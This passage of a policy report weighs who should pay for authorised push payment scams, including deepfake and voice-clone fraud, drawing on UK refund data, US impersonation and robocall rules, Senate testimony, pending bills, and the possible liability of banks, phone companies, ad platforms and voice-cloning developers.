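Banks can refuse a refund if the customer committed fraud or was grossly negligent, according to Linklaters' *The PSR's final decision on fighting APP scams has landed*. They can't use the negligence exception or deduct an excess if vulnerability materially affected the customer's ability to protect themselves.

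The PSR (2026) reports that victims got back 88% of the money they lost, or £316 million, in the 18 months to March 2026. That percentage covers only claims that qualified under the rules, about 301,500 of the 438,300 that people made. Frontier Economics compared refunds with nearly all confirmed losses, including many payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. By that measure, the refund rate rose from 54% before the reimbursement policy to 65% afterwards. It ranged from 21% to 94% between firms, partly because they recorded their data differently. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026) gives a third figure, 97%, for claims within the scheme's scope. Of the three, 65% is the best guide to the share of scam losses that victims recover.

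None of these figures separates scams that used deepfakes from those that did not.

The fall in fraud mentioned earlier, £73 million a year, was a drop of about 21% from 2023. Frontier Economics had no comparison group, because the rules applied to every bank at once, so it relied partly on evidence that the firms with the worst records improved most. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. This pattern would be expected if the refund rules worked, but unusually bad figures also tend to improve without any new policy. The evaluation cannot yet show what happened to investment scams, which victims may take 18 months on average to report.

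Criminals may also have moved to payments that the scheme doesn't cover. Losses to international APP scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. The evaluation's main estimate leaves out this rise. It subtracts £44 million to £56 million a year in extra costs for banks from the £73 million fall in fraud, for a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. A second estimate adds £18 million for scams that victims have not yet reported and subtracts the whole £39 million rise in international scams, which gives a result between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics thinks the true figure is higher, because fraud would probably have grown without the policy.

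The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation on the scheme for December 2026.

### What US law prohibits

*Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro* (2026), by a lawyer and former Homeland Security official, summarises the law on fraud committed with AI as "if it is illegal without AI, it is illegal with AI." The United States has no national law specifically against deepfake fraud, but some states have one.

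The Federal Trade Commission's impersonation rule, which took effect in April 2024, forbids posing as a business, a government body or an officer of either, and allows the agency to seek refunds and penalties in court. The rule covers a criminal who imitates a finance chief but not one who imitates a grandson. In February 2024 the agency proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals, and Ferraro still described this as a proposal in July 2026.

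The proposal would also have made companies liable for supplying a tool if they knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use it for impersonation. The agency has since become less willing to pursue toolmakers. In December 2025 it set aside its own order against Rytr, whose AI writing software could produce fake reviews. Winters calls that decision a "corporate pardon".

In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Callers generally need a person's consent before using such a voice in a robocall, and people who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 per violation, or up to $1,500 if it was deliberate. The ruling became less secure in June 2025, when the Supreme Court decided that trial courts don't have to accept the FCC's reading of that law. It also applies less clearly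 to a fraudster who uses live voice conversion to talk to one victim. Victims who can't find the caller are unlikely to recover money by suing.

### What the Senate committee heard

The Senate Special Committee on Aging discussed AI and fraud against older people on July 29, 2026. The committee's hearing page lists Deborah Del Mastro, a victim of an AI-enabled scam, among the witnesses.

Ferraro's three general recommendations would not change who bears the loss. He wanted education through people older Americans already trust, such as pharmacists and religious congregations; closer coordination between federal and state agencies; and wider use of deepfake detectors and records of a file's origin.

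Winters proposed many more changes, several of which already had bills:

- **Advertising.** The SCAM Act (S. 3774), from Senators Bernie Moreno and Ruben Gallego, would place duties on platforms that sell adverts to scammers.
- **Payment holds.** The STOP Act (H.R. 9331) would let banks hold suspicious payments for a short time. Winters wanted customers to get a decision by the end of the next business day.
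- **Tax.** The Tax Relief for Fraud Victims Act (H.R. 9500) would help people who owe tax on money that a scammer took.

He also asked Congress to limit the sale of personal data and to require voice-cloning companies to confirm that the speaker consents.

The STOP Act had gone furthest by the time of the hearing. The House Financial Services Committee had approved it 51–0, but it still needed votes in the full House and Senate and the president's signature. The SCAM Act, which the senators announced in February, had not become law either. Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

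Taxes can make a loss much larger. Someone who empties a retirement account to pay a scammer may owe income tax on the withdrawal, and since 2018 most people have not been able to deduct personal theft losses. Winters says this affects victims of both romance and investment scams. But the Internal Revenue Service concluded in a March 2025 memo that people can still deduct some losses from investments they made for profit. A parent who pays a ransom to a fake kidnapper cannot deduct the loss.

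Winters also wanted more victims' cases to reach the FBI's Recovery Asset Team, which can freeze about half of the money at risk if it receives a case quickly enough. Of more than 201,000 complaints from older people in 2025, only 642 reached the team. Better reporting could return money to victims without a new rule on who pays, though many of those complaints probably involved cash, cryptocurrency or small sums that the team could not have frozen.

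### Should banks pay?

The main argument for making banks pay is that they can prevent some of the losses. A receiving bank can see when a new account suddenly takes in large sums and passes them on, but it has little reason to act if only the victim loses money. The UK's equal split gives both the sending and receiving banks a reason to act. Winters told the senators that shared liability would complement payment holds, because a hold can stop a scam and a refund can help the victim if the hold fails.

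Paul Benda of the American Bankers Association replied in *Testimony of Paul Benda* (2026) that a criminal may have been talking to the victim for days or months before the bank sees a transaction, and may have coached the victim to lie about it. Benda supported delaying suspicious payments, but wanted legal protection for banks that do so in good faith. His testimony did not propose refunds for authorised payments.

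Critics of refunds also warn of moral hazard, meaning that people may take less care if someone else covers the loss. Frontier Economics found no sign of this in the UK, where banks rejected only about 3% of claims by value for lack of caution. But banks said it was hard to reject claims on this ground, so the low rate doesn't prove that customers were careful. Only 24% of consumers knew about the policy in January 2025, so it couldn't have made most people less careful by then, but the risk could grow as more people learn about it. False claims also seem rare, at 0.5% of claims by value, although some firms suspect more than they can prove.

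Another objection is that banks will block legitimate payments to avoid paying refunds. UK banks did add checks, mostly on payments that looked risky, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges. Use of Faster Payments kept growing, and the evaluation found little evidence of wider harm. It did not quantify the inconvenience to customers like the New Zealander whose bank delayed his gold purchase.

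Most UK firms could absorb the cost of refunds. Their total refunds did not change, because the fall in fraud offset the higher refund rate, but one firm's refund costs rose by 2.6% of its revenue. Refunds could cost far more in the United States. UK consumers reported losing £460 million to APP scams in 2023, while refunding even a tenth of the $68 billion in Gallup's estimate would cost $6.8 billion a year. The two totals measure different things, so the UK's experience is a poor guide to what American banks would pay.

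### Phone companies, platforms and AI developers

UK banks have asked for technology, telecoms and social media companies to share the cost of refunds, according to The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime*. Banks would gain from this, but some evidence supports their case. Benda cited a survey of 14 large US banks, two of which said that 40% of calls appearing to come from their numbers were fake. He also described a phone company that, within two months of opening, handled 136 million calls in a single month, most of them apparently illegal.

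Benda proposed that phone companies check whether a caller has the right to use a number before vouching for it. He also wanted some of them to post a bond of up to $100,000, so that a company couldn't escape an FCC fine by disappearing. The bond would pay penalties rather than refunds. Phone companies can also notice unusual call volumes, but neither that nor a number check would reveal a cloned voice on a single call.

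Advertising platforms have a weaker excuse, because they know who paid for an advert and earn money from it. Winters cited an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Meta took $14.3 million in a year from 30 leading Medicare scammers. Winters's own organisation is suing Meta over scam adverts, so it has a stake in the argument. Benda also backed the SCAM Act, which would require platforms to verify advertisers and investigate reports of fraud within 72 hours. In the survey he cited, social media companies took nearly two weeks on average to remove content that impersonated a bank. A deadline would help, but identity checks alone may not, because Meta's checks failed to stop the scam advertisers described earlier.

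AI developers can make cloning harder. Winters cited a 2025 Consumer Reports assessment, which found that most of the major voice-cloning services it examined lacked basic safeguards such as confirming the speaker's consent. In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan asked ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED whether they confirm consent and watch for scams, according to Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*.

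Making developers of voice-cloning software refund victims would be much harder than making them check that speakers have consented to being cloned. The same software can narrate an audiobook or imitate a finance chief, and the developer never hears the phone call. The victim would also have to show which program made the voice, usually without a recording. Claims would mostly succeed against commercial services that keep customer records, while criminals could switch to free software whose makers may have no money to pay.
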